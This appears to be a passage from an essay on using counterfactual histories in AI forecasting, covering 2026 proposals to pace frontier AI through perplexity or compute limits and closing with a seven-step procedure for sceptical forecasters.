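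The organisers thought the history had broadened the discussion. In the morning the groups mostly criticised the scenarios, and in the afternoon they talked about how institutions might change. But every group heard the history at the same point in the day, so a few hours' practice might also explain the shift. The organisers did no formal evaluation and suggest that future workshops compare groups with and without the historical cases. The workshop also used real history, so it is only indirect evidence about counterfactual histories.

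Such reasoning became urgent in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown to give work on AI's risks time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

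A counterfactual history can expose a gap in such a plan. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to build no model that predicted text better than GPT-4, OpenAI might still have been able to build something like its reasoning model o1, because it made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. This doesn't prove that the limit would have failed, but it gives people drafting one a specific case to address.

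Other proposals would limit compute directly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They require that a substantial restriction substantially slow progress, but the compute-bound and ingenuity models disagree about whether it would. Barnett found that about half of 36 innovations would have fitted under a tight cap, which is a reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz also quotes someone at METR who thinks that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

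*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to such research from 66 to 20 per cent, a 3.3-fold reduction. If the company's total compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach uses for training runs, research would regain its original amount of compute in about ten months. A single cut would therefore cause a delay, and a lasting slowdown would require the share to keep falling or the total to stop growing. On the compute-bound model, efficiency gains would also slow in the meantime.

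A slowdown in AI development would provide evidence that the historical record lacks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a report that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs. If several companies published these figures before and after slowing down, forecasters could see whether efficiency gains also fell. But the companies would choose when to slow down, perhaps just after an unusually fast period, so part of any fall in those gains might have happened anyway.

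Strategists at an AI laboratory also make claims about what the world would be like without it. Amodei writes that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. As evidence of Anthropic's influence, he describes recruits who told rival companies that they had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he says the rivals then took more interest in that practice. The rivals' emails and hiring records could confirm this, and might show whether the rivals had already planned to adopt the practice. They would not show how much Anthropic's competition had sped up AI progress.

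### A procedure for sceptics

A sceptic can accept all of these uses and still doubt that they improve forecasts. The worked example has only two models, and both could be wrong, as the AI Futures Project's model apparently was in November. A forecaster might put a 20 per cent chance on both being wrong and, in that case, give a growing lead and a large effect of the freeze a 50 per cent chance each. If the forecaster also allows for the experiment being unreliable, its result moves the forecast only from 50 to 56 per cent. A change that small may not justify much work, though the same experiment can inform many forecasts.

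The past may also be a poor guide because AI now does part of the research. A cap might slow progress more than it would have in 2018, because AI needs chips even to think, while human researchers could keep thinking when chips were short. Or it might slow progress less, if AI is much better than people at learning from small experiments. Experiments on LSTMs can't show which effect is larger.

Then there is the story itself, since vivid detail and the unpacking effect can both inflate a probability. A forecaster can guard against most of these problems by working in a fixed order:

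1. Write down the forecast and its probability before imagining any altered past, together with what a continuation of the trend would predict.
2. Describe at least two causal models that could explain the real past, and reserve some probability for neither.
3. Look for a change to the past whose consequences differ between the models and that an experiment or a record could test. Drop any history on which the models agree, however interesting it is.
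4. Get the probabilities of each result from someone who doesn't know it, and describe the possible outcomes in equal detail.
5. Examine the evidence, allow for its errors and recalculate. If there is no evidence, return to the original forecast unless the exercise exposed a definite mistake.
6. List what has changed since the period the evidence comes from, and move the forecast less if the changes affect the causal claim.
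7. Add a prediction that events will settle soon even if the condition in the main forecast never comes about, and compare its score with the trend's. For a forecast about a compute cap, this could be how far a laboratory's efficiency gains will fall in the year after it cuts its research compute.
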